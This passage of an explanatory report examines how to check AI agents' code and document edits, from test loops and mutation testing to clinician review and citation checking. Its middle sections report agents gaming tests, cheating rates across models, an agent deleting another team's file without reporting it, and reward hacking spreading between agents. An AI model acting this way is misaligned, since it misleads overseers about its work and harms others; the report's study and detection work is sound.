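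Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a project that began without such a check. Three agents rebuilt the code of a 2009 shooter, and a fourth reviewed their changes. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and their version started up, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out other parts, and the reviewer had accepted the explanations in their comments instead of comparing the code with the original game.

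The team then added an automatic comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* reports that the agents tried to cheat it at first, but the rebuilt game now contains 99% of the original functions, and 83% of them match exactly. The project took three months and an estimated 600 to 700 billion tokens. The comparison exposed a problem that a month of visible progress had hidden, but it may not account for all of the improvement, because Heumann's team had no parallel run without it and the agents' instructions and models also changed over time.

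Even when there is an exact match, *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* leaves questions of style and legality to the project's maintainers. A match also reproduces the original's bugs. Heumann's team had to postpone modernising the game because any deliberate improvement would fail the comparison.

TechSpot notes that the same approach works wherever someone can compare old and new outputs, including in banking software. The owner of the invoicing program could run last year's invoices through the old and new versions and compare the tax totals. Any difference would suggest a regression, but the comparison would miss a fault that affects only a kind of invoice she didn't issue last year. It also wouldn't help with the refund date, because the old program had no refunds.

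### Human time

A test loop takes up people's time mostly at the start, while approval takes some for every change. Liang and colleagues asked three professional developers to build web applications with and without their loop. Without it, the developers spent an average of 4.7 minutes of a 15.2-minute session testing the site and writing new instructions. The session was longer with the loop, at 18.7 minutes, but the developers did nothing after the setup.

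However, the developers had to revise the tests that the system proposed, and the reported times for manual work don't include the time spent on this. In a larger trial, the system proposed an average of 23.5 tests per application. At 15 seconds each, reading them would take almost six minutes, more than the 4.7 minutes saved.

Tests save time when they are reused. A test that takes w minutes to write and replaces a manual check of c minutes makes up its writing time after w/c changes. If the owner spends ten minutes writing a test for tax totals that would take two minutes to check by hand, the test saves time from the sixth change, which an agent may reach within an hour. Running the test takes very little time or money. In the BOBA experiment, a typical check took 16 to 17 seconds, and Cuadron and Gupta estimate that the computing cost about a tenth of a cent per check, not counting the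 cost of writing the tests or making repairs.

A test is also as thorough on its hundredth run as on its first, whereas Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. But a test spares the owner only the checks it contains. To protect the refund deadline, she needs a test with a refund request that is in time only if the 30 days start from payment. She could write it in a couple of minutes, or have the agent write it and spend a few seconds reading the dates.

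## What gets through when the tests pass?

When a change passes its tests, some developers take this as proof that it is correct, as Dhanorkar and colleagues found. How far they can rely on a pass depends on the share f of changes that are faulty before testing, and the share d of those faulty changes that the tests detect. If every sound change passes, the probability that a change is faulty although it passed is

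f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)]

Suppose 30 of every 100 changes are faulty. Tests that detect 80% of the faulty changes stop 24 and let 6 through, along with the 70 sound ones. So 6 of the 76 passing changes, or about 8%, are faulty. If the tests detect only half, 15 of the 85 passing changes are faulty, or about 18%. A more reliable agent can make up for weak tests. If only 10 changes in 100 are faulty and the tests miss half of them, about 5% of the passing changes are faulty.

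### Why repeated attempts weaken the tests

The detection rate d also depends on how the agent uses the tests. An agent in a test loop keeps changing its work until the tests pass, so the faults that remain are ones the tests can't detect.

Suppose the agent has misunderstood the task, so every version it writes is faulty, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing the tests. Over five attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This lowers the tests' detection rate from 0.8 to 0.33 and raises the share of faulty work among passing changes from 8% to 22%. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that repeats the same mistake will keep failing, which makes the effect smaller, but one that reads the tests and writes code to satisfy them could get faulty work through much more than 67% of the time.

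Test loops still help when the agent fixes the faults. In the first example, the tests sent back 24 faulty changes. If the agent fixes all of them, 6 of the 100 finished changes are faulty. If it gets 6 of the 24 to pass without removing the fault, 12 are faulty. Once more than about 8% of the repairs leave the fault in place, a larger share of the passing changes is faulty than if the developer had thrown the failed changes away.

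### Patches that passed and maintainers' verdicts

Tests can detect a broken requirement only if someone thought to test for it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives an idea of how much they miss. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three Python projects to review AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The 296 patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

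The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed it as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automated checks and ignored missing tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore expresses its results as a percentage of that baseline. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and METR concludes that roughly half of the passing AI patches wouldn't be merged. Without the adjustment, the published figures imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the passing AI patches.

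Many of the rejected patches worked. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Better tests could detect the first two problems but would do little about poor code. So the rejection rate can't be used in the formula as the share of faulty work, though it does show that maintainers often have more to do after a patch passes the tests.

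The gap may be smaller today, since the newest model tested is more than a year old. Each agent also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. But the human fixes for these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average, and a larger change can involve more requirements that no test covers.

The tests rarely rejected valid patches. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task in another project where the tests import a function by a particular name. A correct fix doesn't need a function with that name, so many valid solutions fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes such problems to people having written the tests to check one specific change, often after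 a long discussion, and not to set a general standard for solving the task.

The formula assumes that sound work always passes. If the tests rejected one sound change in ten, the 8% in the first example would rise only to about 9%. The bigger problem is that the agent would start repairing code that already works.

### Breaking the program to measure the tests

A tool such as TDAD can choose which existing tests to run, but it can't reveal that one is missing. For that, a developer can break the program on purpose. *Mutation testing* creates many copies of the program, each with one small alteration, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy. A test "kills" one of these mutants by failing on it. The mutation score is

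killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test could kill it.

If the tests in the invoicing job request one refund on day 10 and another on day 60, a mutant with a 31-day limit passes both, and the developer learns that no test checks the limit itself. Another mutant might count from the payment date. If every invoice in the tests was paid on the day it was issued, this mutant survives too, which gives the owner a reason to ask which date is right. But if the agent's tests require the issue date and the owner wanted the payment date, the tests kill the mutant that does what she wanted, and the mutation score goes up.

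Mutation scores are a reasonable guide to how well tests detect ordinary coding mistakes. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of them, tests that exposed the fault also tended to detect more mutants, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate change. Some of the remaining faults don't resemble such changes. Mutation only alters existing code, so it can't imitate a feature that the programmer forgot to write.

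The method also takes computing time. Testing 500 mutants one after another takes more than two hours at 16 seconds per run, the typical time for a check in the BOBA experiment. That is too slow to run after every edit but easy to run overnight.

### Random inputs and formal proof

Tests can also miss faults because they try too few inputs. In *property-based testing*, a developer writes a rule that should always hold, and software generates random inputs to look for cases that break it. The owner's rule might be that the refunds on an invoice never add up to more than the customer paid. She doesn't need to work out the right answer for each invoice.

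How well random testing works depends on how rare the fault is. A test of 500 random invoices has less than a 1% chance of missing a fault that affects one invoice in 100, but more than a 99% chance of missing one that affects one in 100,000. Random inputs have still exposed many faults in well-tested software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs and compared the results from different compilers, the tools that turn source code into runnable programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

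With *formal proof*, a developer writes the requirements in a mathematical language, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets them for every possible input. Some of the best evidence for this method comes from the same compiler study, which tested CompCert, a compiler with a formally proven core. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no case where the proven part produced wrong code, although they did find faults in unproven parts.

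A proof guarantees that a program meets its written requirements, but those requirements can be wrong. An agent could validly prove that the invoicing program grants refunds for exactly 30 days after the issue date, even if that rule is a mistake.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

The refund date passes all of these checks if the same misreading affects both the code and whatever the agent compares it with. Suppose the 30 faulty changes in every 100 consist of 20 coding slips and 10 misunderstandings of the request. If the agent's own tests detect 80% of the slips and none of the misunderstandings, they stop 16 changes, and 14 of the 84 that pass are faulty, or about 17%. Even if the tests detected every slip, 10 of the 80 passing changes would be faulty.

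The figures from FeatureArc, the benchmark of features that change over several stages, are worse. Its published percentages imply that agents' own tests failed in only about 30% of the stages where the hidden tests showed the new feature was faulty, and in about 23% of the stages where it was sound. Some of the faults were presumably slips that the agent could have tested for but didn't, so shared misunderstandings may explain only part of the result.

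Having someone else write the tests helps if they make different mistakes, but people often make the same ones. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) compared 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Two language models trained on much the same text may well have even more in common than two students.

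A second model can still catch slips, as the independent verifier did in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. But if the owner wrote only "within 30 days" in her request, the second model has no more information than the first about which date she meant, so she has to supply the date herself.

### Approving the tests instead of the code

A user can check the agent's tests and rely on them to check the code. TiCoder asks users about tests on which different versions of a function disagree, and treats each answer as a statement of what the user wants. According to *Intent Formalization*, the user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined", and the tests she approves stay in the project to guard against later regressions.

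The 15 professional developers who tested TiCoder were much better at judging AI-written code when they used it (p < 0.001), and most preferred working with it. But the benchmark functions had clear right answers, and the developers had nothing else to attend to.

People can also approve a wrong test. Programmers in the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues recognised only 49% of the incorrect assertions they saw. Those assertions were general rules written in code, whereas TiCoder's tests give a particular input and its result, which is probably easier to judge. The owner could quickly answer a question about one customer's refund, but she might not notice a wrong variable name in a line of code that decides the same thing.

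Imperfect approval is still worthwhile. In the example with 10 misunderstandings in every 100 changes, if the owner notices half of them when she reads the tests, the share of faulty work among the passing changes falls from about 17% to 11%. She needs to read only the tests that define what the program should do, not those that just guard against slips.

### How often agents cheat

Sometimes the tests are adequate but the agent gets around them. It might delete a failing test, or add code that checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer. Researchers usually count this *test gaming* as a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

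Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, has current rates for 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, meets its goal by a route that defeats the goal's purpose, or oversteps a limit it ought to respect. The two sources give these rates:

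| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition is broader than test gaming and includes agents that are dangerous to work with but haven't fooled a test. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

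The estimates are also rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little. The difference between 1% and 50% is too large to be chance, and a developer who relies on a test loop should probably consider it when choosing a model. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

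Reports from ordinary use give less evidence of how common test gaming is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A model labelled 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering, and nobody has verified that the events happened. People can also only complain about cheating they notice, and a user whose tests all pass has little reason to look for it.

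### Looking for the cheat in the log

A developer could have a second model read the agent's log and look for cheating. HackBench, a benchmark from Meta, tests how well this works. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, a report in the Chinese trade press, says that it contains 169 agent runs with an average of 264 commands each. In the median run, only one command was a cheat. The benchmark scores how well a model finds that command:

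F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged commands that were cheats, and R is the share of cheats that the model flagged. Claude Opus 5 did best with a score of about 65 out of 100, which is what a model would get if it found 65% of the cheats and 65% of its flags were right. All but one of the other models scored below 53. Some raised many false alarms, and others missed most of the cheats. The researchers themselves inserted the cheats into 128 of the runs, so the scores may differ for cheats that agents come up with on their own.

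UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a model in the same way to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

Planting a loophole makes cheating much easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A company could do the same on a few practice tasks before trusting an agent with its own code. That would measure how often the agent takes the planted loopholes, though perhaps not how often it would take ones the company hasn't thought of.

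### Tests the agent can't see or edit

The software around an agent can stop it from rewriting its tests by making the test files read-only or by restoring the original files before the final run. This takes little effort, and there is little reason not to do it. But the agent can still read a test and write a special case to pass it.

Hidden tests catch code that works only on the visible test cases. If the agent's code returns the right answer only for the 1 March invoice in the visible test, it will fail a hidden test with a 2 March invoice. Random inputs also catch such code when the software draws them after the agent has submitted its work.

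A hidden test becomes less useful each time the agent learns its result. The earlier calculation with five attempts applies here too, because an agent can keep submitting until something passes. But Cuadron and Gupta found that agents repair their work better when they know which tests failed. A developer can get most of both benefits with two sets of tests, one that gives the agent feedback as it works and one that runs only at the end. If work fails the final set, a person should look at it before the agent tries again.

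Agents sometimes solve a test task with information they weren't meant to have, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls "solution contamination". This is a serious problem for public benchmarks, because a fix may already be online. It matters less for a private invoicing program, as long as the hidden tests aren't stored anywhere the agent can search.

The FeatureArc results show that hidden tests expose bad work. The rates from Gray Swan don't establish whether agents cheat less when they know about such tests.

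### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special cases for the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem.

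When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code. Software labelled code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. A further experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

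Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this difference may be because some problems are easier to cheat on, and agents with a cheating teammate were more likely to be working on one of those. So Vaid also planted cheats in the file. A single accepted cheat more than doubled the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna, which went from 44% to 96%. The increase was even larger for gpt-4.1 (9% to 86%), while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

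Rejecting the cheat gave only weak protection against other agents copying it. When the file included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each piece of code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 (34%) still cheated.

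That 34% is hard to interpret because the experiment had no group that saw an empty file. In the earlier experiment, the same model cheated in 6% or 44% of cases when the file was empty, depending on whether its instructions contained the sentence about acceptance. The audit result is better evidence because only the label changed. A likely explanation is that agents who see an accepted cheat learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. If the cheat is marked as rejected, they no longer have that permission, but they can still copy the working code.

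Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

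Cheating seems to carry over to a new problem mainly when the agent still has the earlier conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Cheating is unusually tempting in these experiments because honest code can't pass the tests. Most tests in an ordinary project are sound, so agents would less often have to choose between cheating and failing. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But OpenAI has found tests that reject valid work, and an agent working under one is in much the same position as Vaid's agents.

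### Teams that share a test loop

With many agents, at least one is likely to cheat even if each rarely does. If each of 20 agents has an independent 4.1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is about 57%. At 0.8%, it is about 15%. Agents may cheat more in Gray Swan's scenarios than in everyday work, so these numbers are only illustrative. What happens next depends on whether the other agents see the cheat and how it is labeled.

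Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This should stop most special cases from getting the label, although the experiments didn't test it. Vaid leaves another obvious step, removing rejected cheats from the shared record, for future research. In the meantime, it seems sensible to let agents see one another's code only after it passes the hidden tests, and to start each new task with a fresh agent.

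Honest agents can also warn the others, but they have to do so early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. A chat message reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents, but an honest agent's note in the shared file, above its own code, made almost no difference.

Agents therefore need a quick way to suspend a faulty test. If one of the invoicing program's tests expected the wrong tax total, an agent that noticed should be able to suspend it and ask the owner about it. Otherwise the other agents will keep failing that test until one of them writes a special case to pass it, which the rest can then copy.

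## How can changes to a document be checked?

An invoicing program stops with an error if an agent deletes a function it needs, but a refund policy still reads well without its sentence about faulty goods. A test also can't compare the policy with a single correct text, because "within 30 days of payment" and "up to 30 days after you pay" are equally good. Contracts and medical letters have the same problems, so they don't come with a ready test suite. A program can still check the parts of these documents that have a definite right answer.

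### Checks that need no judgement

Before the agent starts, software can save a copy of the policy and let the owner mark the section that the agent may change. A program can then check several things:

| Check | Example from the refund policy |
|---|---|
| Required sections are present | The policy has sections on deadlines, exceptions and how to claim |
| Totals add up | In a worked example, a $100 item and $8 of tax give a refund of $108 |
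| References resolve | "See section 4" leads to a real section, and the link to the claim form opens |
| Protected passages are unchanged | The paragraph that the firm's lawyer approved matches the saved copy exactly |
| Edits stay in the requested part | The agent was asked to change the deadline, so any change to the exceptions fails |

Comparing the new text with the saved copy is probably the most useful of these checks for an editing job, because it shows every deletion and unrequested change, whatever the document is about.

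Text that an agent extracts from a source needs a looser comparison. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a system that shows the user how closely each generated entry matches the wording of the source. This can expose an invented entry, but it is poor at finding small changes. "Within 30 days" and "within 90 days" share 13 of their 14 characters, so they would score about 93%.

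### Repair loops for text

Document checks can run in a loop, like tests for code. Failures go back to the agent, and a person takes over if repairs keep failing. The software can automatically restore a protected passage from the saved copy, which is safer than having the agent retype it. Edits outside the requested part need more care, since changing a deadline may also require updating the list of common questions. The agent should be able to ask permission for that change.

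None of these checks would catch the wrong refund date. "Customers have 30 days from the invoice date" is a valid sentence in the right section. A program could compare the policy's deadline with the one in the code, but both contain the same mistake.

Some loops use a model to compare each statement with a trusted source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested such a loop on answers to medical questions. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed errors, and 32 answers (1.7%) still had a genuine error after the loop. But only 45% to 51% of the model's alarms identified real errors. Most alarms concerned statements whose wording had changed a threshold or the scope of a rule, and rewording can change a refund deadline in the same way.

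False alarms lead to the loss of correct text if the loop deletes whatever is flagged. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three kinds of repair on 916 answers containing 7,926 claims, of which a model had marked 3,014 as doubtful. Deleting all the doubtful claims left 62% of the original number. Replacing them with text from the source where possible left 72%, and having a model rewrite them left 79%. If half the alarms were false, as in the cardiology study, deletion would have removed about 1,500 correct claims, yet the result would look like an improvement if the loop counted only wrong statements.

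### What a model judge adds and misses

A model judge can check for conflicts in meaning that a program can't detect. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests models on contracts with planted contradictions, either within the contract or between the contract and the law. In the invoicing job, a judge could flag that the policy counts from the invoice date if the judge also had an email in which the owner mentioned the payment date.

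Judges are much worse at noticing missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a shortened copy and asked what was missing. Models did poorly, and did worse when less was missing, so a single deleted clause may be especially hard for them to notice. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models in that benchmark scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding inserted text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. Those models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. When both versions are available, an ordinary comparison program can list every deletion, and the model can then judge whether each one matters.

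A newly drafted document has no earlier version to compare it with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a clinical note written from a recorded consultation. After the researchers removed an important examination finding, a model that judged the note as a whole still passed it. A check that went through the consultation fact by fact found the omission. The owner could check her policy in the same way, against a list of facts it must contain, such as the deadline, its starting date and who pays for return postage.

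An LLM judge can also rely too heavily on the information it receives. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models noticed that a document cited a clause that was no longer in force. The judges saw the old and new versions of the clause, and in some tests they also saw its status in an official record. Some of these tests used a damaged record that no longer linked some old clauses to their replacements. In five of six comparisons, judges caught fewer of these clauses with the damaged record than with no record, and in one the catch rate fell from 41% to 7%. Each comparison used only six to nine clauses. A simple lookup would have missed the same clauses, so adding a model doesn't make up for an incomplete record.

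Laban and colleagues likewise found, in their work on DELEGATE-52, that model judges captured little of the real change in a document. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared a model judge with a physician on 100 AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford. The physician found errors in 57 drafts and the model in 43. When the model also received up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies, it flagged only 36 drafts, but it identified 58% of the specific errors the physician had found, up from 29%. It still missed many breaches of clinic procedures, and some of those procedures may exist only as staff knowledge. Past examples therefore seem worth supplying, but they can't include a rule that nobody has written down or followed in an earlier reply.

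### Clinicians reviewing AI drafts

Physicians often leave an AI model's drafts unchanged, even though they know more about their own clinics than the model does. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit an AI draft directly, they left 110 of the 144 answers (76%) unchanged. One surgeon usually tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he kept a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

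Leaving a draft alone was often reasonable. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, judged the answers based on drafts more accurate and complete than those written from scratch. They rated 7 of the directly edited answers and 14 of the handwritten ones as harmful. The surgeons who edited the drafts also corrected some real mistakes, including a statement telling patients that no needle goes into the eye. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the 76% can't be used as a miss rate.

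In everyday work, how much people edit AI drafts varies widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors left 143 of 960 AI-written clinic notes (14.9%) unchanged and altered a median of 9% of the words. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the AI draft for 58% of 919 messages, and fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text.

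At Stanford, clinicians used 132 of 1,570 drafts. Chen and colleagues' model judge found 0.27 errors per draft in those the clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians seem to reject many of the obviously bad drafts. Some subtle omissions, such as failing to refer a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. These differences were at most about one percentage point, which could be just one or two of the 132 messages, and the judge misses many errors. But the pattern is plausible, because a busy clinician can notice a wrong name in the greeting more easily than a missing warning.

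*For the record*, a review of research on clinical notes, makes the same point about omissions. It also cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. So careful review can work very well, at least when the errors are in the text the reviewer reads.

Planting errors in a document is a direct way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted student writing, 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors, which included invented citations, faulty reasoning and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The best of the four groups caught 61%.

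A checklist of error types may help reviewers catch mistakes. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that experts reviewing AI answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed invented citation details on their own. One expert noticed only because the mistake was in the expert's own name. When the experts had a list of error types, invented details were among the errors they reported most often.

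### Invented citations in signed court filings

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it contains, so the signature works as an approval gate. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company.

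Many of those cases involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) uses the same database to count US decisions that involve a lawyer, and finds 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

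These counts can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing or how many the courts missed. Wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by judges may explain some of the increase. But hundreds of lawyers signed filings with invented citations that they could have looked up, even though the penalties can be severe. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court ordering one lawyer to pay more than $55,000. Pfefferkorn, who studied which lawyers file such documents, notes that the problem has continued despite professional training and court orders on AI use.

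Output from specialist products still needs to be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools. It also mentions a new court rule that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings exist.

Software can do part of that work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, planted five kinds of citation error in excerpts from legal briefs. They then gave a GPT-5 agent access to legal databases and the web:

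| Error | What a checker needs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database of cases | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | A database of cases | 97.1% |
| The quotation isn't in the case | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the argument | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with official page numbers | 18.2% |

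The agent caught 82.8% of the errors overall, nearly 20 percentage points more than the same model without search. It did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave them out. The published summary gives no false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear how much extra work the agent would create for a court clerk. For non-existent cases and wrong names, a program that looks up each citation is enough, and a law firm could run it before anyone signs. A person could then spend their time checking whether each case supports the argument.

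### Accepting edits one at a time

Chatbots often return a whole rewritten draft, leaving the author to work out what has changed. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals and found that 17% copied such drafts verbatim. They built InkSync, an editor that marks each suggested change in the document and lets the author accept or dismiss it. If a change adds new information, InkSync warns the author and suggests web searches to verify it. It also records which text came from the model, so that a second person can audit the document later.

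In one experiment, people customised travel emails using either an ordinary chatbot or one that placed marked edits in the document. People worked faster with the marked edits. Their emails were also slightly better, but that difference could be due to chance.

In another experiment, 35 people edited similar emails while the researchers made the model suggest roughly equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate edits. When participants could accept or dismiss each edit but had no warnings or suggested searches, they stopped 23.4% of the inaccurate ones. With warnings and suggested searches, they stopped 43.5%. When someone also audited the finished email, the two checks together stopped or detected 73%. Everyone seems to have done the version without warnings first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

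The 23.4% figure is a reason for caution about edit-by-edit approval, since a person can accept each change without checking whether it is true. The searches worked because participants could look up facts about travel destinations, which took an average of 44 seconds. A warning might draw the owner's attention to the words "from the invoice date", but she would have to remember what she had meant, because she wouldn't find the right date on the web.

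### Showing the source or explaining the answer

An interface can also show the evidence for a statement. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Each person had the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI explanation of the answer. The last two columns follow from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance:

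| Support | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups (81% to 86%), even though they differed in how many errors they caught. People given an explanation accepted more answers, whether right or wrong, so they did well on the correct answers and badly on the wrong ones. They were just as confident as the others.

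The experiment was not an entirely fair test of explanations, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. An explanation from a model that tries to find fault might help more. But agents normally explain their work to support it, so the result is relevant to the summaries that users read after an edit. For answers that combined information from several places, people were also more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. A short extract can leave out the exception that makes a statement wrong.

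*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing the calculations behind a claim affects readers' judgment of its accuracy. Ninety people rated ten claims about a shop's website data, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The wrong claims averaged +1.63 with no explanation, +0.03 with computer code, and −2.17 with the linked calculations. Ratings of the correct claims rose from +1.11 to +2.79 when people saw the calculations.

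That is a large effect, but the researchers had highlighted every mismatch in red. So the experiment tested whether people believe a correct warning, not whether they can find an error by reading the calculations themselves. A real system would have to detect the mismatches first, and would sometimes highlight a correct claim or miss a faulty one.

### Tracked changes or the whole text?

Tracked changes reduce the amount of reading. At 250 words a minute, a 6,000-word contract takes 24 minutes to read, while 150 changed words take less than a minute. Tracked changes also show deletions, which rereading doesn't, because the remaining text may still read smoothly. The software should identify the changes by comparing the new document with the saved copy, because an agent that marks its own edits may leave one out.

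The main weakness of tracked changes is that they don't show what the agent should have changed but didn't. If the owner corrects the deadline in one section, the old date may remain in a list of common questions, with no mark beside it. The EditPropBench tests showed that models often miss such passages too. Tracked changes are also less useful after a major reorganisation. Many comparison tools show a moved section as one long deletion and one long insertion, so a number that changed during the move is easy to overlook.

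None of the studies discussed here directly tests whether people catch more errors by reviewing tracked changes or by rereading the document. For a small edit, it seems sensible to inspect every tracked change and then search the rest of the document for related passages. After a reorganisation, or before signing an important contract, someone should also read the whole text and check it against a list of what it must contain.

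### After the document has gone out

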